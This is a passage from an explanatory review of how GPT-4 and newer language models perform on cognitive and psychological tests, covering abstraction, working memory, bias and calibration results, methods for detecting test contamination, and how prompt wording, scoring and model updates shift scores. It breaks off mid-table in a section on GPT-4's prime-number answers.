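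When asked for only an answer, GPT-4 transferred a simple analogy to a new alphabet less reliably than people did. GPT-4 Turbo could do about as well as people when it could use code and write more than the answer. The two sides of the exchange still disagree about whether working with an unfamiliar alphabet is part of analogical reasoning or an auxiliary demand, and more data on the same problems probably won't resolve that. This matters to someone choosing a model because the same model can look much better or worse at analogies depending on which tools it has.

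Neither side tested the newer models that write out reasoning by default. Other work on analogies also gives mixed results. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies involving word meanings, while GPT-4 fell short. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) concludes that the models it tested still struggled to transfer analogies the way people do.

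### Abstraction in coloured grids

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Each idea appears in many puzzles, so a solver who understands the idea should do well on most of them.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gave GPT-4 the grids as text, with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 solved 33% of the puzzles, and people solved 91%. GPT-4V received the 48 simplest puzzles as images and solved about a quarter, while people solved 95%. GPT-4 solved about two-thirds of those same puzzles as text, so the images seem to have made them harder. This fits the evidence from the Wechsler puzzles that these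 models saw shapes poorly. The text version isn't quite fair either, because people see an enclosed square at a glance, while a model has to work it out from rows of numbers.

Later models closed most of this gap. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% on ARC, the harder puzzle collection that ConceptARC is modelled on, and about 88% with far more computing power. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC again and also asked for the rule behind each answer. With text grids, the best reasoning models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grid more often than people's did. With images, the models were much less accurate, though they sometimes stated the right rule even when they failed to apply it.

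### Memory for the letter two places back

Psychologists use the n-back task to test working memory. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task, a person who sees G, V, G should say "match" at the third letter. The task gets hard quickly because the person has to keep the last *n* letters in mind and update them at every step.

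Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, ran the *n*-back task on GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. The model's performance fell as *n* rose from 1 to 3, as people's does, and the researchers concluded that it has a similar limit on working memory. As with Digit Span, the comparison with people is questionable because the earlier letters stay in the model's context window.

Hu and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation. They gave the task to eight models and found that some failures come from misunderstanding it, as Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBattery*, a later comparison of many models. Suppose a model is supposed to do the 2-back task but compares each letter with the one just before it:

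| Letter | Right answer (2-back) | Answer if the model does 1-back |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd: G, after G, V | Match | No match |
| 4th: G, after V, G | No match | Match |

The model gets both letters wrong although it has compared them correctly. Its score looks like a memory failure and would probably drop as *n* increases, because "three places back" is easier to misread than "one place back". Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is forgetting or doing the wrong task, but researchers can detect the latter by checking whether its wrong answers would be right for a different *n*.

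### Adding when removing takes less work

People who want to improve something tend to add to it, even when taking something away would be easier. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o share this bias. One task was to make a pattern in a four-by-four grid symmetrical by filling or emptying boxes. The other was to edit a news article summary so that its word count fell outside a forbidden range.

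The alteration was in how much work each option took. In one version, adding and removing took equal effort. In the other, removing took less. For the summary, this meant cutting at least 6 words or adding at least 18. The table gives the share of solutions that added boxes or words:

| Task | People: equal effort | People: removing easier | Model: equal effort | Model: removing easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
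| Grid, GPT-4 | 66% | 29% | 54% | 69% |
| Summary, GPT-4 | 57% | 39% | 78% | 91% |
| Grid, GPT-4o | 69% | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| Summary, GPT-4o | 63% | 50% | 99% | 94% |

When removing was easier, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o added nearly every time, regardless of the effort involved. Uhler and colleagues suggest that the models learned the bias from written language, where words for adding are more common than words for removing, and exaggerated it.

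It is hard to tell, though, what strategy GPT-4 used in the grid experiments, if any, because it made the pattern symmetrical in only 8 of 340 attempts. People succeeded at least 80% of the time. The researchers counted a solution as "adding" if the final grid had more filled boxes, even if it was still not symmetrical, so a model that filled boxes almost at random could appear biased toward adding. In the summary task, a wordy model would appear to have the same bias.

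The evidence for GPT-4o is better, at least for the grid. GPT-4o usually described its changes in words and also drew the finished grid, and the two often disagreed. Its descriptions were right only 7% to 15% of the time, but its drawings were right 61% to 73% of the time. That left enough correct drawings to analyse separately, and 95% of them added boxes, compared with 47% of people's correct solutions. So errors don't explain GPT-4o's preference for adding in this task. (The human figures have a weakness of their own, because the researchers could use only 309 of the 772 people who took the grid task in this second study.)

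Only 20 of GPT-4o's 540 summaries met the word limit, too few for a similar check. GPT-4o almost always made the draft longer, which may still matter to a user who asks for a tighter one.

### Whether GPT-4's confidence tracks its accuracy

A model that is often wrong is still useful if it is less confident when it's wrong. Researchers can measure this by pairing each right answer with each wrong answer and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence. This fraction, called the AUROC, is 1 if confidence separates right from wrong perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. For example, if a model gives its right answers confidences of 90 and 70 and its wrong answers 80 and 60, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

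Yoshizawa and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with people on Japanese general-knowledge questions. Hou and colleagues report that GPT-4's AUROC was lower than people's when each question had four options, but not when it had two.

Part of the reason may be that two-option questions are a less sensitive test. Suppose someone knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest and always knows which are guesses. With two options, half the guesses are right, and these low-confidence right answers limit the AUROC to about 0.88. With four options, only a quarter of the guesses are right, and the AUROC can reach about 0.93. A real difference between GPT-4 and people would therefore be somewhat easier to detect with four options. GPT-4 may also have been worse at judging its answers when it had more alternatives to rule out, and the two results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

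## Evidence on whether GPT-4 had seen the test items

A high score is weaker evidence of ability if the test was in GPT-4's training data. Outside researchers can't search that data, so they have had to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. "Seen" can also mean several things, because training data can include different kinds of text about a test, and each kind weakens a different conclusion.

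| Text in the training data | What the model could learn from it | Conclusion it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The items alone | The wording, with the problem still to solve | That the items were new to the model |
| The items with their answers | The answers | That the model can solve similar problems |
| The scoring manual | Which kinds of answer earn full marks | That the model has more ability than people, who don't know the marking rules |
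| Papers that discuss the test | The usual mistake and the expected answer | That the model reasoned its way past a trick |
| Many tasks of the same kind | A procedure that works for all of them | That the model has a broader ability |

Prior exposure is less of a problem for tests of stored knowledge. Someone who learned a word by reading its definition still knows the word, so the dictionaries in GPT-4's training data don't by themselves make its vocabulary score suspect. The score would be suspect if the training data also included the marking guide for the tested words.

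### How a protected test leaks

Publishers restrict access to many clinical tests, but a single copy on a public website can defeat the restriction. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) note in *Time Travel in LLMs* that the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face was hosting two language datasets whose licences prohibit redistribution. Test-takers can also post questions they remember, and research papers often print sample items.

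Clinical test material seems to have leaked into training data too. *GenPT* (2026) examined projective tests, in which a clinician asks a person to interpret an ambiguous picture. It asked multimodal models, among other things, whether they had seen a picture and which trait it was used to assess, and concluded from the answers that the models had very probably trained on the pictures. But a model may answer that it has seen a picture when it hasn't, and it could have learned what the picture assesses from an article about the test.

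Developers can also include test material in training data by accident or on purpose. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, contains a marker so that developers can filter it out. OpenAI nevertheless found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its results. It deliberately added part of the training sets of GSM-8K and MATH to improve GPT-4's mathematics. These training sets are separate from the test questions but contain the same kinds of problem. GPT-4's score of 82% on prealgebra problems from MATH in Dhingra and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to practice on very similar problems.

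### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test, which only the developer could do for GPT-4. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both texts and picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each exam question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, the question counted as a match. OpenAI then compared GPT-4's scores on matched and unmatched questions. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

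| Exam | Questions | Share matched | Score on matched | Score on unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 40 | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 19% | 73% | 75% |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 16% | 94% | 95% |
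| AP English Literature | 55 | 82% | 76% | 60% |

If GPT-4 had been reciting answers, it should have done better on the matched questions than on the unmatched ones. On most of these exams it didn't, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. The medical exam is the most informative because it has about 200 matched questions. Its figures make an advantage of much more than five points unlikely, assuming the matched and unmatched questions were equally hard. AP English Literature shows a large advantage, but only ten of its questions were unmatched. The search found no matches for the bar exam.

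The search had gaps, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. It looked at the text of the questions and ignored the answers, so a match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the solution. OpenAI also didn't search the data from the human-feedback stage, which it considered too small to be likely to contain any particular question. And small edits can hide a copy. Suppose someone edits a question so that only a fifth of its 50-character stretches survive. The chance that at least one of three random stretches still matches is

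1 − 0.8³ = 49%

so the search would miss about half of such copies.

OpenAI's 50-character check would miss nearly all fully reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded versions of coding problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data is public. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in one benchmark and for every problem in another. OpenAI's check caught 6.5% of these reworded copies for the first benchmark and 0.27% for the second. OpenAI's results are therefore decent evidence about word-for-word copies but very weak evidence about paraphrases.

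### Asking GPT-4 to finish an item

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can give it the start of a test item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu did this with the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and seven public datasets, mostly of news, reviews and sentence pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick ten random items from one part of a dataset, such as its training set or test set.
2. Give the model the name of the dataset, the part, and the beginning of the item, and ask it to complete the item exactly.
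3. Compare each completion with the original.
4. Flag that part of the dataset if at least one completion is an exact match or at least two are near-exact.

GPT-4 was flagged on 7 of 14 dataset parts, including the test or validation items of three datasets. In one example, GPT-4 was given the dataset's name and a sentence in which a dog chased a cat up a tree and "it waited at the top", then asked for a second sentence that follows from the first. GPT-4 produced the original, "The cat waited at the top." Without the dataset's name, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning.

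This example is less convincing than it looks, because a person who had never seen the dataset might well write the same short sentence. GPT-4 may also have inferred the style from the dataset's name. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) added a useful control by including a prompt with the wrong dataset name. The paper found signs that GPT-4 had seen two sets of questions about documents, but called the evidence inconclusive.

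Golchin and Surdeanu report that their best method was right in all 14 cases for GPT-4, but they checked it against two human experts' judgments of the completions, since nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data. Two other experiments give stronger support. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and the method then detected all three. It also flagged the GSM-8K training set as part of GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI says it used some of that set.

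A failure to complete an item is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it. If GPT-4 could recite 10% of a dataset's items, a random sample of ten would contain none of those items about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model may also refuse to reproduce text that might be under copyright, or have memorized an answer but not the wording of the question.

### Knowledge of items and knowledge of scoring

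The closest thing to an audit of psychological tests covers personality and values rather than ability. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires. They separated what a model remembers about the items from what it knows about the scoring:

| Task | GPT-4o | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write an item, given only its number | Similarity to the original of 0.40 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
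| Fill in the missing keyword | 40% correct | About 25% for the weakest models |
| Say which trait an item measures | 0.98 out of 1 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Say how many points each answer earns | Off by 0.10 points | Off by 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose an answer that earns a given score | Off by 0.77 points | Off by 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

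GPT-4o reproduced the wording of the test items only partly, but their scoring almost perfectly. Han and colleagues treat both results as contamination, but the scoring results are ambiguous. A well-read person who had never seen the test could guess that an item about being reserved measures extraversion, and that agreeing with it lowers the score. The keyword task is better evidence of memorization, although some of the missing words are also easy to guess.

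Newer models show more knowledge of personality questionnaires. GPT-5 filled in 79% of the keywords and came within 0.10 points of the target score on average. A model with that much knowledge of a questionnaire can produce almost any personality profile on request. The equivalent for an ability test would be knowing which kinds of explanation earn two points instead of one. None of the audits described here tested whether GPT-4 had this knowledge of the Wechsler scale or the Montreal Cognitive Assessment.

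### Comparing the published order with a shuffled one

Memory for the order of the items can also give a model away. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, join a dataset's items into one long text and measure how probable the model finds it. They then shuffle the items many times and measure each version:

difference = log probability of published order − average log probability of shuffled orders

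If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the dataset should not, on average, assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. A difference reliably above zero is therefore strong evidence that the dataset was in the training data. The other methods here lack this kind of guarantee against false positives.

Oren and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity by training a small model on text containing ten planted test sets. The test detected all seven sets planted at least ten times and missed all three planted once. In a further experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. They then tested several open models and found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the same method on other open models and flagged three of them on several multilingual datasets.

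Neither study tested GPT-4. The method requires the probability a model assigns to a long text supplied by the tester, and chat interfaces don't usually provide that probability. The method would also work poorly for many cognitive tests, because their items often run from easy to hard, and a model might assign that order a higher probability than other orders without having seen the test.

More recent detectors also have problems. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on 25 open models, using cases where they knew what was in the training data. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. One detector compares the suspect items with items the model hasn't seen, and it raised false alarms when the two groups differed in style or difficulty. Another writes its own comparison items and needs more text than a typical benchmark contains.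 The third gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset the model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such methods can't replace a developer's records of its training data.

Later training can also hide evidence of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a contaminated model further with reinforcement learning. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.57 after 64 steps to 0.53 after 156, where 0.5 is chance. This matters more for current reasoning models, which get a lot of reinforcement learning, than for the original GPT-4.

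### Old items against new ones

A tester without access to the training data or the model's probabilities can write new items and compare scores. If GPT-4 gets 90% on the published items and 80% on equally hard new ones, memory for the published items may explain the gap. But small sets of items can't reliably show a gap of this size.

The number of items needed in each set, *n*, depends on the two true success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

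n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 90% and 80%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

So the tester needs 196 published items and 196 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Many of the tests described in earlier sections have 20 items or fewer. With 20 in each set, the chance of detecting that fall is only about 14%, and the new-item score would have to drop to roughly 53% to give an 80% chance of detection. A report of "no significant difference" on a short test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the published items. This applies to Strachan and colleagues' comparison of published and new social stories.

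Running the same items again doesn't solve the problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, count all of a model's answers to one item as a single observation, because treating them as independent would inflate the sample size. If GPT-4 has memorised one story, repeating that story in 15 chats won't show whether it has memorised the others.

The problem gets worse if the model has seen only some of the items. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of items an audit has to check:

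n ≈ [2.486 / (a × e)]²

Here *a* is the share of items the model has seen, and *e* is the gap between seen and unseen items on the detector's score, in standard deviations. The formula assumes a one-sided test with the same thresholds as above. If *e* is 0.5, the audit needs about 25 items when the model has seen all of them and about 618 when it has seen a fifth. These figures are rough, because the formula proved unreliable in the researchers' own trials when it gave small sample sizes.

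The new items also have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to achieve. When ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of emotional intelligence tests, people scored 24 points higher on one new version than on the original. Without those human scores, researchers could have mistaken a model's lower score on the original for a real weakness. If a new test were harder than the original, they could also mistake a drop in the model's score for a sign that it had memorised the original.

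*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The average score of six models fell by 7 points when the questions referred to things indirectly, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. Memorisation could explain this, but indirect wording can also make a question harder for anyone. The study's other two checks gave very different estimates of contamination. A text search flagged 13.8% of questions, while a test that asked models to guess hidden parts of the questions flagged 72.5%.

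### Questions from after the cut-off

Researchers can avoid writing new items by using questions that first appeared after a model's training data ends. The training data for the first version of GPT-4 mostly ended in September 2021. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used this date to study two websites that had been publishing problems for years: Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles.

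Because newer problems might be harder, the researchers did not just compare average scores. They also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 had learned solutions from the web, it should do better on widely shared problems, but only among those from before its training cut-off.

The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 did better on older programming problems that were mentioned more often on GitHub. Among 6,738 older Codeforces problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case, after adjusting for difficulty. Among 1,378 newer Codeforces problems, the estimated change was zero, give or take about 1.4%. For older Project Euler problems, the corresponding increase in odds was 48%. GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so newer Project Euler problems.

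This is probably the best outside evidence that GPT-4 had seen particular test problems. Popular problems might be easier in ways the difficulty ratings miss, but that should also have helped GPT-4 on the newer ones. The results don't show how many of its correct answers came from memory. The researchers found no sign of prior exposure in one of their other checks, where GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of widely shared problems than those of obscure ones.

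OpenAI's text search found no contamination on Codeforces, which is consistent with Roberts and colleagues' findings because OpenAI used ten recent contests. GPT-4's very low rating in those contests was a fairer measure of its skill than its success on old problems. Roberts and colleagues cite an informal test by Horace He in March 2023, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Although the sample is small, a split that extreme would almost never happen by chance if the two sets were equally hard, so it is evidence of contamination.

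GPT-4o shows a similar drop in some programming languages. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), its success rate in Java fell from 52% on tasks from before its training cut-off to 33% on later ones, and in Scala it fell from 36% to 22%. It stayed about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. If the drop were only because the later tasks were harder, the OCaml and Haskell scores should have fallen too, although they were already low and had less room to fall.

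Other exams show a much smaller drop. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 questions and 0.396 on those from earlier years. Some of that gap may exist because the earlier questions were easier, since at least one earlier exam was unusually easy. A web search and a completion test suggested that GPT-4 had seen about 6% of the questions.

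A test published after a model's training cut-off may still overlap with its training data. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after the cut-off, and an update can move the cut-off, as it did for GPT-4o. New exams may also reuse old questions with different numbers.

### What success on new items rules out

Researchers who think GPT-4's abilities are real often argue that it also does well on new items. This is a strong argument against the claim that it was reciting stored answers. If GPT-4 gets 90% on published items and 85% on equally hard new ones, memorized answers can explain only about five points of its score on the published items.

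The reply is much weaker against the claim that GPT-4 had been trained on the same kind of task, which was the remaining doubt about Hagendorff and colleagues' sums. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such training can help by training Olmo 3 on half of the items in a benchmark of reasoning stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other. Training on reworded copies helped as much as training on exact ones. When the researchers mixed in reworded copies at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on unseen stories still rose by 10 to 11 points.

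Comparing scores on old and new items would not have revealed the effect of training on the benchmark. Suppose a model would score 70% on both sets without that training and scores 90% on both with it. The training added 20 points to each score, but the difference between the sets is still zero.

Whether the 20-point gain is a problem depends on what the score is for. A company that wants a model to solve more stories of the same kind gets one, but the score would mislead a psychologist who wants to measure general reasoning if the gain doesn't carry over to other tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues found no gain on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those before and after, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show one.

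## Effects of prompt wording, answer format and repetition

Even if GPT-4 has never seen a test, its score can change while the model and the questions stay the same. Human tests limit this problem by using a fixed script, so any odd wording affects everyone in the norm group in much the same way. A researcher who rewrites the script for a chatbot loses that protection.

| What can change | How it can move the score |
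|---|---|
| Instructions | A synonym or a punctuation mark can lead to a different answer |
| Answer format | A model may do worse if it has to reply with a single letter |
| Order of items or options | Earlier answers stay in the context window, and a model may favour options in certain positions |
| Requested persona | A model told to answer as an expert, or as a human, may answer differently or refuse |
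| Written reasoning | Written steps work like scratch paper |
| Temperature | A higher setting makes answers vary more between runs |
| Scorer | A strict marking program may reject a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Model updates | The same name may refer to a different model a month later |

Even with the temperature set to zero, a model's answers can vary between runs because of rounding differences in the computation, changes to the provider's systems and unannounced updates (Lin, 2026, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*).

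### One vocabulary test, three sessions

In *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, Klein and Kovacs (2024) gave a vocabulary test to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, running GPT-4. Each item lists nine words, such as begin, believe, add, buy, stop, start, design, read and spend, and the test-taker picks the two closest in meaning. The test is adaptive, so each new item is chosen to suit the ability suggested by the answers so far. Each chatbot answered 20 items in each of three sessions, and some items came up more than once.

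The totals were high and steady. Bing outscored 92%, 95% and 96% of the reference group in its three sessions, and ChatGPT outscored 94%, 95% and 96%. Every score was above the average for native English speakers with a doctorate. (The reference group of 9,093 people wasn't representative and included non-native speakers, so these figures aren't ranks among native speakers.)

The individual answers were much less consistent. Of the 33 items that a chatbot was given more than once, 14 (42%) got different answers in different sessions. The margin of error is about 17 points either way because there were so few items.

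These two results are compatible. An adaptive test converges on items that the test-taker has roughly an even chance of getting right. If each attempt were independent, two attempts at the same item would disagree half the time, but the lucky and unlucky answers would partly cancel out in the total. People answer more consistently, because someone who knows the word "gorge" today will usually know it next week. Klein and Kovacs argue that the two results undermine the usual idea of reliability, which assumes that a test-taker has a stable true score and that the rest is measurement error.

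Some mistakes were also unlike human ones. One list included "large" but not "big", yet a chatbot answered that the closest pair was "large and big". In many such cases the chatbot had answered the same item correctly in an earlier session, so gaps in its vocabulary don't explain the errors.

### Problem-solving tests given repeatedly

In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), Speed, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, found that total scores can also be unstable. Speed gave GPT-3.5 the same problems four times between 1 June and 10 July 2023. GPT-4 got fewer runs because ChatGPT limited subscribers to 25 questions every three hours.

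In the remote associates test, the test-taker sees three words, such as fountain, baking and pop, and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them (soda). Solving the insight problems depends on noticing a hidden assumption. In one, a dealer realises that an ancient coin stamped "544 B.C." must be a fake. The analytic problems are two logic puzzles, one solved by 55% of people and the other by 61%.

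| Test | GPT-3.5, four runs | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates (22 items) | 9% to 45% | 50% and 59% (two runs) |
| Insight problems (5 items) | 1.5 to 3.5 correct | 4.5 correct (one run) |
| Analytic problems (2 items) | None correct | None correct |

GPT-3.5's best score on remote associates was five times its worst, so a researcher who tested it once could have reported either. GPT-4 did better in both of its runs, but two runs are too few to estimate reliably how much its score would vary.

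The marking may also have been stricter for the models than for people. For "river, note, account", GPT-3.5 gave the right word, "bank", but explained it with "notebook", and Speed gave no credit. Ten of GPT-3.5's 22 answers in July contained errors of this kind. A person who writes down only "bank" gives no explanation that could be marked wrong.

Speed also asked the models to pretend that they weren't AI, then gave them personality questionnaires. GPT-3.5 complied in June. By 4 August both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused, so a researcher using the same prompt two months later couldn't have repeated that part of the study.

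### Colons, quotation marks and synonyms

The instructions in Speed's study were nearly constant. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting, such as spaces, capitals and punctuation. On one task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 4% when colons followed the labels "passage" and "answer", and 83% without the colons.

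GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to format. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for the best and worst on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the two was 6.4 points, but it was at least 15 points on a quarter of the tasks and reached 56 on one. These gaps are between the extremes of 320 formats, however. If the scores followed a bell curve, a 6.4-point gap would mean a standard deviation of only about 1 point, and two formats picked at random would usually give similar results.

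Formats that suited one model didn't reliably suit another, so comparing models with a single format can be misleading. When one of two Llama 2 models led by at least two points in one format, switching to another gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves, using 20 models and 39 tasks. They left out GPT-4 because the full set would have cost thousands of dollars, but they ran a smaller experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three older OpenAI models. Two of the more extreme results for GPT-3.5 Turbo came from putting quotation marks around the words it had to compare:

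| Instruction | Without quotation marks | With quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the length of two words and say which is longer | 4% | 70% |
| Say which of two words has a greater number of letters | 55% | 24% |

The same small change helped with one wording and hurt with the other, so a tester couldn't have guessed which prompt would work best. The 4% score is also suspiciously low, since picking one of the two words at random would give about 50%. Poor skill at comparing lengths can't fully explain it. Either GPT-3.5 Turbo systematically chose the shorter word, or the scoring program rejected most of its answers.

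### Wrong answers or wrong marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how the answers are marked. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. They then marked the results in two ways. The first used fixed rules, such as searching for an answer in an exact form or checking which option the model rated most probable. In the second, another language model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

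Under the fixed rules, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation.) The ranking of the four open models also became far more consistent, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

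This is good evidence that rigid scoring can create large swings. Rigid scoring may also explain part of the GPT-3.5 gaps that Sclar and colleagues found, because they checked whether each reply began with the expected text. But individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. When people marked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some of the 12 templates and a wrong one under others. These changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they may not on a psychological test with 20 items.

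In many of the GPT-4 studies described earlier, people scored the answers, which avoids the errors caused by the strictest scoring methods. Wording still affected the results. For example, GPT-4 got every faux pas item right once the question asked what was "more likely".

### How sensitive newer models are

Results for newer models are mixed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and told the models to reply with a letter. The table shows how many points each model lost, on average, under the most harmful change of each type:

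| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Prompt changes accounted for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers were right. Half is an upper limit because they ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

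Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that prompt wording had almost no effect on scores across 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku compared three prompts: a minimal one, one that asked for an expert persona and a structured method, and one that allowed only a letter as the reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a prompt to help, but two small models that scored around 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points. On a separate test of only 77 questions, one of those small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, but this difference disappeared on the larger set.

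Turning off the reasoning that models do before answering had a larger effect, lowering scores by up to 8 points. This may partly explain why scores varied so much less in Ku's study than in *Brittlebench*, where Romanou and colleagues gave GPT-5 little room to reason. Ku also left the questions intact, while the most damaging changes in *Brittlebench* put errors into the question text.

Changing the prompt can still strongly affect some newer models' answers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal task when the prompt included worked examples, and to 45.5% when it didn't. "Yes" was correct for about half of the questions. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about a model's choices and found no reliable shift in the answers of any of the four models.

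Open-ended tasks may be more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature from another planet and scored how unusual its structure was. Across five rewordings, GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6, although each average came from only ten responses.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A model update can change a score even if the researcher keeps the prompt the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, they asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported.

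A reply that July, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could do well on this test by always answering "prime". It added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither could really do the task. The March version would list the possible divisors and then write that none of them divided the number evenly, without doing the divisions.

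Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The March score looks like evidence of real skill, but the choice of numbers matters here too. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A test-taker who called these composite and everything else prime would score

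(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%

The score alone can't show whether GPT-4 did more than look at the last digit. The reply had avoided this problem by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30.

A second task gives clearer evidence about what changed. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, and then to 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. Chen and colleagues ran both tasks with and without an instruction to work step by step:

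| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
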